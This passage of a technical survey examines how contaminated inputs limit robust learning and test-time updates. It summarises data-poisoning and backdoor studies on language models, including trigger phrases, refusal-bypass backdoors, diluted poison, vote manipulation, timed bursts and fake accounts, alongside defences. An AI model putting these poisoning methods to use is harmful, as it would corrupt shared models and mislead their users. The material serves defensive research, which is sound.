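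Wang and Tan's algorithms fit a normal distribution by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the data. They are much easier to run than methods that use a neural network as the classifier, but some are less accurate. The error due to contamination grows like ε, √ε or ε√d, where d is the number of dimensions, depending on the version and how the error is measured. At ε = 1% and d = 100, both √ε and ε√d are ten times as large as ε. These rates are guarantees for particular algorithms and don't prove that every fast algorithm must do as badly.

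For the mean of normal data, the remaining gap is small. The spectral filter's error is of the order of ε√log(1/ε), which is only 1.7 times ε when ε = 5%, ignoring constants. Some attackers can only shift the centre of otherwise normal noise. Against them, every known method that reached arbitrary accuracy in high dimensions took exponential time until Diakonikolas and colleagues found a fast one in 2025. More fast algorithms may still be found, but none can beat the errors in the table under the same assumptions.

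### A model that follows its users also follows their imitators

A limit on adaptation itself follows from the same argument, although no published theorem seems to state it for test-time updates. Suppose all inputs used to come from a distribution P, and 5% now come from a new distribution R, such as pictures from a new camera. If the change is genuine, the benign distribution is now 0.95P + 0.05R, and the model should adapt to it. If an attacker is sending the new pictures, the benign distribution is still P, and the model should ignore them. The stream is identical in both cases, so any model that adapts to the new camera adapts equally to the attack.

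Suppose the update tracks a mean, and R lies 10 standard deviations from P. Full adaptation would move the mean by 0.5. A rule that moves it a share s of that distance makes an error of 0.5(1 − s) if the change is genuine and 0.5s if it is an attack. The two errors add up to 0.5, so reducing one increases the other. In the earlier example with requests in Welsh, the coordinate-wise median kept 13% of a genuine minority's influence, and it would have given an imitator the same 13%.

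A reliable upper limit on ε helps when a large share of inputs changes. If an operator knows that at most 5% of inputs are hostile and sees that 30% of all inputs have changed, at least 25% have changed genuinely. When a hospital replaces all its scanners, the model can therefore safely follow most of the shift. The conflict is hardest to resolve for small groups, because an attacker could supply all of their inputs.

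A slight shift in every input can also be ambiguous. At ε = 5%, an attacker who can replace inputs can imitate a shift of up to 0.125 standard deviations in all benign values, such as a slightly dirtier lens might cause.

#### A theorem about clean and corrupted data

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove a closely related result for systems that learn from a fixed record of past decisions. The learner knows ε but not whether an attacker has altered the data. If it is guaranteed to find the best policy given enough clean data, it fails badly on some corrupted datasets, however large they are.

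In one example, a learner must choose between options A and B, and an attacker can change up to 5% of the records (ε = 5%). Suppose that 5% of the records concern A, all of them successes, and that B succeeded half the time. Perhaps A always works, or perhaps it never works and the attacker changed every record of it. The records are the same in both cases, so a learner that chooses A when the data is clean must also choose A when the records are false. Its success rate is then 0% instead of the 50% it would get from B.

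The example works because option A is rare in the data. Zhang and colleagues show that if the data cover all options well, a learner can do nearly as well as possible without knowing ε. A learner that can still act in the world can also avoid the problem by trying A and seeing what happens.

#### Information that breaks the tie

Waiting for more of the same inputs doesn't help, because a genuine change and an imitation of it produce identical streams. The operator needs other information that differs between the two.

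- Correct labels show whether the model's answers to the new inputs are right, so they can stop it from reinforcing its own errors. They do not show who sent the inputs. Normalisation statistics from correctly labelled pictures can still be wrong for benign users if an attacker chose the pictures.
- Trusted samples address the question of origin directly. If 5% of genuine users have a new camera, a random sample of 60 inputs from verified users has a 95% chance of including at least one picture from it. If the share is 1%, the sample needs about 300. The sample has to be recent, because trusted data from before the change would make every genuine newcomer look like an attacker.
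- User identity shows whether the new inputs come from many people or from one busy account. It helps to the extent that opening accounts is expensive.

Checking an answer with a tool, such as by running code the model wrote, works like a label for that input. None of this information has to cover the whole stream, so a service whose inputs are almost all unlabelled and anonymous could still use a small, well-chosen sample to decide whether to keep an update.

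### Rules that ignore who sent what

User identity matters even more when updates repeat. Karimireddy and colleagues consider n workers who send gradients to a server in each round, a share ε of whom are hostile. They call a rule permutation-invariant if shuffling the gradients among the workers in any round does not change the result. This covers every rule that uses only the current round's gradients, including the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum. It also covers rules that keep past totals without recording who contributed what, so averaging the model's parameters slowly does not avoid the problem.

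The theorem is that for any such rule there is a training problem on which the final loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least a constant times

εσ²/μ,

however many rounds the training lasts. Here σ² is the largest variance of an honest worker's gradient noise, and μ is the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply it rises around its minimum. A small μ means a flat valley, in which a slight push moves the parameters a long way.

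The proof again builds two situations that look identical to the server. One example has 1,000 workers, ε = 6%, σ = 1, μ = 1 and a single parameter x.

In the noisy problem, every worker is honest, and the loss x²/2 − 0.1x is lowest at x = 0.1. Each worker sends the gradient x 99% of the time and x − 10 the other 1%. The average is x − 0.1, the correct gradient, and the variance is just under 1.

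The loss in the attacked problem is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0, and every honest worker sends exactly x. In each round, the attacker imitates the noisy problem by having about ten of the 60 hostile workers send x − 10. The exact number varies at random, as it would with honest noise.

In both problems, the server receives about 990 copies of x and ten of x − 10. Unless it tracks who sent them, it cannot determine whether the minimum is at 0.1 or 0, so it ends up at least 0.05 away from the minimum in one of the two problems. In general, the minima are σ√(ε/6)/μ apart, and because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the minimum, the extra loss is of the order of εσ²/μ. The constant factor is small, since here εσ²/μ is 0.06 but a model halfway between the minima has an extra loss of only about 0.001.

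#### How worker momentum escapes the limit

The remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its own gradients instead of the latest one:

m_new = (1 − β) × gradient + β × m_old.

With β = 0.99 this averages over roughly the last 100 rounds. In the noisy problem, different workers send the rare gradients each time, so every worker's average settles near x − 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, if we ignore the slow movement of x. In the attacked problem, only the 60 hostile workers send x − 10. Even if they take turns, each must send it in about one round in six, so their averages lie near x − 1.67 while the honest workers' averages stay at x. A robust aggregator can easily reject a minority that far away.

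Karimireddy and colleagues prove that combining a robust aggregator with momentum removes the permanent error. Over T rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient shrinks in proportion to √((1/n + ε)/T). Hostile workers still slow training, since the number of rounds needed to reach a given value grows in proportion to 1/n + ε, but they can no longer stop the gradient from approaching zero. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 or 11 of them hostile, momentum generally improved all five robust rules tested.

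The proof assumes that all honest workers draw from the same data, so the error from benign diversity remains.

#### Why momentum fails when the attackers change

If the attacker controls a different random set of workers in each round, any given worker sends x − 10 about 1% of the time, exactly as in the noisy problem. Each worker's full history looks the same in both situations, so momentum cannot distinguish them. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound then applies to every algorithm, with or without memory.

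A public service whose inputs come from new anonymous visitors is close to this case. Keeping separate momentum for each account would restore some protection if the same people kept coming back and the attacker could not easily switch accounts.

#### Distance from a real test-time update

The theorem shows that every rule does badly on some problem, and that problem has one parameter and a simple bowl-shaped loss. A neural network's loss has a far more complicated shape, with many nearly flat directions. The formula would give a larger error in those directions, but it doesn't apply to such a loss, and the permanent error for a particular network and attacker might be much smaller.

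The proof also requires εn to be at least 4(1 + ln t) for t rounds, or at least 32 hostile workers for 1,000 rounds and 60 for a million, so it doesn't cover a batch of eight prompts with one hostile prompt. It assumes that hostile workers can send any gradient, which someone writing a prompt cannot do. It also assumes a fixed loss, whereas with self-made rewards the goal changes as the model changes.

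### Corrupted rewards and the number of things to learn

When a system learns the value of many different actions, the attacker gains another advantage by concentrating on one of them. Zhang and colleagues study this in linear Markov decision processes. These are sequential decision problems in which the rewards and the chances of moving to each next state are linear functions of d known features. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of

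d × H × ε,

where H is the number of steps in a task and ε is the share of records that the attacker changed.

In the simplest case, each combination of situation and action has its own feature, so d is the number of combinations. If there are 20, at least one accounts for at most 5% of the records. An attacker who can change 1% of all records can make all the changes there, corrupting at least 20% of that combination's data. This can shift its apparent reward by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If another action's reward lies halfway between the true and apparent values, the learner cannot determine which action is better, and either choice could lose about 0.1 per step.

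At d = 1/ε the attacker can replace all the data on one combination. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is fundamentally impossible once d reaches that size. With ε = 1%, 100 features are enough. When estimating a mean, by contrast, the best error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The difference arises because every record contributes to the estimate of a mean, whereas here the records are divided among many separate estimates and the attacker chooses which one to corrupt.

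The bound holds even if the attacker changes only rewards, even if the attacker plans the changes without seeing the actual dataset, and even if the learner decides how to collect the data. When the data cover all features evenly, the loss of an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues has the same dependence on d and ε as the bound, so only the dependence on H could be improved.

Later work found the same pattern with a different measure of corruption. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) measure corruption as the total amount ζ by which the attacker distorts rewards and transitions over n recorded tasks. Their lower bound is of order dζ/n, and their algorithm nearly matches it if the operator knows ζ and the data explore all features well. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial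 Corruption* (2024) gives a bound that divides the total corruption by the number of tasks and by a measure of how well the data cover the problem, so poor coverage raises the bound, as a larger number of features does.

A language model that updates on its own votes differs from all of these settings. Its features are not known in advance, its behaviour is not linear in them, and it produces both the answers and the rewards. An attacker cannot directly change the reward on someone else's prompt. Live training on users' reactions is closer to those settings, since an attacker can fake reactions to one rare kind of request.

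The concentration argument needs weaker assumptions than the theorem, only that the system learns some behaviour mostly from a small part of the stream. Sharing parameters across tasks may weaken the argument, because the system then learns about rare requests from common ones too, but it can also spread damage from one task to others. No bound of this kind seems to exist for large networks.

Ye and colleagues built a neural-network version of their method that gives less weight to records on which ten separately trained networks disagree. Its average score across three simulated robots and four kinds of corruption was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same method without the weights. Their proof does not cover this version. Such networks tend to disagree most where data are scarce, so the weights would also reduce the influence of rare but genuine experience.

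## When the number of hostile inputs matters more than their share

For some behaviours, adding benign data doesn't make a fixed number of hostile inputs less harmful, even though it lowers the hostile share, ε, on which all the limits above depend. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in language models with roughly the same number of hostile examples whether benign data was scarce or plentiful.

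### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the training set

The best-known evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It concerns ordinary training data, not test-time updates. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

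Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a rare trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, meaning that the model would write gibberish only when its input contained the trigger.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference in ε that had little effect on the outcome.

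The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. According to the curve they fitted to the results, the attack needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to succeed 80% of the time, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the required share falls from 3% to about 0.03%.

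Writing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Follow-up results are mixed. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found across 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples also determined whether a more complex backdoor formed, but no run with fewer than 750 produced one. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested another complex behaviour. It appeared on only 1.4% of test prompts after 2,500 poisoned documents and on 20% after about 500,000, and each figure comes from a single training run.

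Success also depends on which examples the attacker uses. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports success rates from 3% to 80% for the same number of poisoned examples, so 250 examples is not a universal threshold. The finding that extra benign data gives little protection against this kind of backdoor seems to carry over best.

### Benign inputs repair only what they exercise

A likely explanation is that the restoring strength h in the displacement formula differs between behaviours. A benign maths problem pulls the model back towards correct maths but hardly affects its response to a phrase that the problem doesn't contain.

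A toy model shows how this turns a share into a count. Let x be the model's progress towards the hidden behaviour, which appears at x = 1. Each hostile input adds 1/250. A benign input pulls x back only if it exercises the same behaviour, which a share r of benign inputs do, and the pull is proportional to x. The average change per input is then

(1/250) × [ε − (1 − ε)rx].

If every benign input exercises the behaviour (r = 1), x levels off at ε/(1 − ε), so the behaviour appears only if more than half of the inputs are hostile. If none do (r = 0), 250 hostile inputs are enough, whether the stream contains 10,000 benign inputs or 10 million. For r between 0 and 1, the attack eventually succeeds if hostile inputs outnumber the benign ones that exercise the behaviour.

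The hostile share therefore still determines the outcome, but it must be measured among only the inputs that exercise the behaviour. An attacker who pairs an invented phrase with an unusual response controls nearly all of those inputs, even with a tiny share of the whole stream.

The persistence tests by Souly and colleagues fit this account. It took fine-tuning on about 100,000 ordinary examples to remove the backdoor from the poisoned Llama model. In another test, they taught GPT-3.5 to answer in German after a trigger. Just 100 examples of German questions with English answers then cut the attack's success rate below 30%. The models and behaviours differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

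*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a more general rule. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, a training set of N examples tolerates at most about N/n poisoned ones. Suppose one benign input in 100,000 exercises some behaviour, and learning it takes ten such inputs. Then n is a million, and a stream of a million inputs tolerates about one hostile input. The rule is unproven in general and leaves out constant factors, but it too suggests that very few hostile inputs can corrupt a rare behaviour.

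Average accuracy is unlikely to reveal such an attack. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) proves that a simple classifier's accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to ε², where ε is the attacker's share. An attacker whose share is a hundred times smaller needs a trigger ten times as strong against a linear model, but only about three times as strong against a model that learns its own features.

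Anchors and resets help here because they act on every behaviour, including those that benign inputs never exercise. With h = 0, an anchor of strength λ limits the displacement to εG/λ, which again depends on the share of hostile inputs. In the toy model, if the system reset after every 10,000 inputs, the attacker would need 250 hostile inputs between resets, or 2.5% of the stream.

No one seems to have measured how many hostile inputs are needed to corrupt a test-time update, so 250 is only a placeholder. The real number would depend on the size of each update. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. The attacker's task is also harder at test time, because in TTRL the model has to produce and reward the unwanted response itself, whereas an attacker who poisons training data writes that response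 directly. The prompts that combined harmful requests with maths problems show that this can happen in TTRL.

### When more benign data makes the attack work

Extra benign data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers. Each prompt asking for a list mentioned the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. The fine-tuned copy never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

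Next they added 100,000 clean lists, which reduced the hostile share of the data from 100% to under 5%. The same model had written these lists without the German instruction, for requests that didn't mention Michael. The copy trained on the mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of those that didn't, so diluting the hostile examples had activated the backdoor.

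The same effect appeared in three other experiments. In the first, archaic bird names led a model to adopt a 19th-century persona. The second used examples of a model gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that asked it to, and measured harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In the third, a small image classifier learned to read digits with a white patch as sevens. All the rates are for inputs that contain the trigger.

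| Unwanted behaviour | Poisoned examples without clean ones | With clean examples of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72% |
| 19th-century persona (8-billion-parameter model) | 8% | 72% |
| Misaligned answers | 7% | 16% |
| Reading other digits as 7 | 10% | 61% |

This happens because the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and a trigger (the name), so the model could link German to either. Training tends to link German to the task. Ordinary conversations don't contain that task, so no German appears in them. The clean lists show the same task without German, so only the name can explain the German in the poisoned examples.

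Clarke and colleagues express this in a regression model. The fraction of the unwanted behaviour that the model shows when it sees the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% on their own. Adding 5,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. Unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

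The experiments support the main parts of this account. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the model never answered in German. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone also had no effect. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, the model answered in German most often, 59% of the time, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and never when all of them were.

The model still needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor, even with 100,000 clean ones. More clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

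This is consistent with the theorems on worst-case bias. An attacker with a larger share can always use the surplus to send benign-looking inputs, so the worst possible attack never gets weaker as ε rises. However, a given set of hostile inputs does not necessarily become safer when more benign ones surround it.

A test with only hostile inputs is not necessarily the worst case. Khattar and colleagues, for example, tested their combined prompts at ε = 100%, and the same prompts could have a larger or smaller effect in a mixed stream. Operators also can't show that a suspicious batch is safe by training a copy of the model on it alone. Diluting suspicious inputs with trusted ones of the same kind might make them more harmful by supplying the contrast they lack on their own.

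How far this extends to test-time updates is unknown. The language-model experiments fine-tuned two small models on responses the researchers had chosen. The results also depended on the optimiser. One of the models never learned to answer in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method.

### Votes from a single user

A related attack uses a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulates a user who can only send prompts and vote on the answers. This user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one whenever the model picks it. The developer later trains the shared model on everyone's votes, so the false statement can reach other users.

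In the main experiments, on a 7-billion-parameter model, the number of hostile votes again mattered more than their share. Without hostile votes, the model chose false financial news in 34% of multiple-choice questions. This rose to 73% with 100 hostile votes among 10,000 ordinary ones. With 200 hostile votes in a total of 2,000, it was only slightly higher, at 81%, although the hostile share was ten times as large. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

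Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile votes all push in the same direction, while ordinary votes are "largely orthogonal" to it. This would make h close to zero in the displacement formula.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Even when half of 10,000 votes were hostile, false statements appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of solutions after 200 hostile votes. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. The attack was also much weaker under DPO, where an invented fact appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers, compared with up to 65% under the main method.

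### Bursts and fake accounts

Even where the share is the right measure, an attacker who controls the timing can make the hostile share of a single batch much higher than that of the stream. Suppose 5% of prompts are hostile and each batch holds eight. If the hostile prompts arrive at random, about one batch in 2,700 is at least half hostile. But on a day with 8,000 prompts, an attacker who times the 400 hostile ones could fill 50 of the 1,000 batches. No aggregator can protect the updates from those batches, because they contain no clean prompts.

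An attacker can also prepare the model for a burst in advance. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes an attack whose early inputs do little visible harm but make the model more sensitive to a particular later batch. That batch causes the damage in a single update, before a monitor can react. In the paper's tests, this attack got past anomaly detectors and gradient clipping better than simpler attacks.

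A backdoor attack, however, may work better when poisoned inputs arrive steadily than when they arrive all at once. Souly and colleagues found that packing poisoned examples densely into batches increased the number needed for the attack to succeed. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

An attacker can choose the hostile share ε by creating fake accounts. Making up a share ε of all users takes ε/(1 − ε) fake accounts per honest user, so with 100,000 honest users, reaching 5% takes about 5,300 accounts. But if 250 hostile inputs are enough to change a behaviour and each user is limited to one input per day, 250 accounts can change it in a day and one account can change it in 250 days, however many honest users there are.

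Three simple defences address different parts of the problem.

| Defence | Burst from one account | 250 inputs spread over months | Many fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per user | Stops it | Helps only if it covers the account's whole history | Fails if accounts are cheap |
| Random batching | Breaks it up | No effect | Breaks up bursts but leaves ε unchanged |
| Delayed updates | Allow time to notice it | Little effect | Allow time to find linked accounts |

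Random batching means collecting inputs for a while, perhaps a day, and shuffling them before the update. In the example with 8,000 prompts a day, a batch that is at least half hostile would then occur only once every two or three days. Shuffling has to be combined with a robust aggregator, because under plain averaging the 400 hostile prompts contribute about the same total whether they arrive together or apart. Such an aggregator can override one hostile prompt in a batch of eight, but it also suppresses rare legitimate requests.

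A delay gives the operator time to test an updated model before releasing it, although testing won't reveal a backdoor unless the test inputs happen to include its trigger. Delays don't suit methods such as Tent, which update on each batch before returning predictions for it.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) offers another reason to use time as a defence. When extra poison takes almost no work to add, the number of hostile inputs is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. The paper instead measures how early an attack began and how long it lasted, since no attacker can send inputs into the past. A service could, for example, learn only from accounts that are at least a month old. Someone who opens 5,000 accounts today would then have to keep them undetected for a month.

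For a service with accounts, a lifetime limit on each user's total influence seems the best starting point, because it addresses both the share and the number of hostile inputs. It does little for a service with anonymous visitors, which would have to rely more on anchors and resets.

### Broad behaviours still follow the share

Share is still a good measure of contamination when the damage is broad. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled share of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share, so the damage rose steadily with the share. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do, because a few hundred bad documents would barely change an average over all text.

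The exponent a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained, so an operator can't apply one model's exponent to another. In theory, a should be 2 if a small share ε of bad data moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε and the loss is lowest at the clean solution. The loss would then rise with the square of that distance, and doubling ε would quadruple the damage. The fitted exponents weren't whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but informative examples in the data.

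Broad damage depends on the share of hostile inputs because benign inputs constantly exercise the affected behaviour, so r is close to 1. It is also harder to cause, because poisoned examples that change one prediction may not affect another. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that an attack on overall accuracy must harm many different test inputs with the same set of poisoned examples.

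Whether a behaviour counts as broad depends on the traffic. On a service that mostly receives maths problems, maths accuracy is broad, but refusal of harmful requests is not, because benign users rarely trigger it. Khattar and colleagues' maths-only updates usually had little effect on harmful compliance. That is consistent with a restoring force near zero, though nobody measured the force on a model whose refusals had already weakened.

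An operator could add examples from a trusted source to each update, pairing harmful requests with refusals. This should help preserve ordinary refusals, but it may not prevent a backdoor that a trigger activates. In the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, the training data included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, for every poisoned example, and the backdoor still formed.
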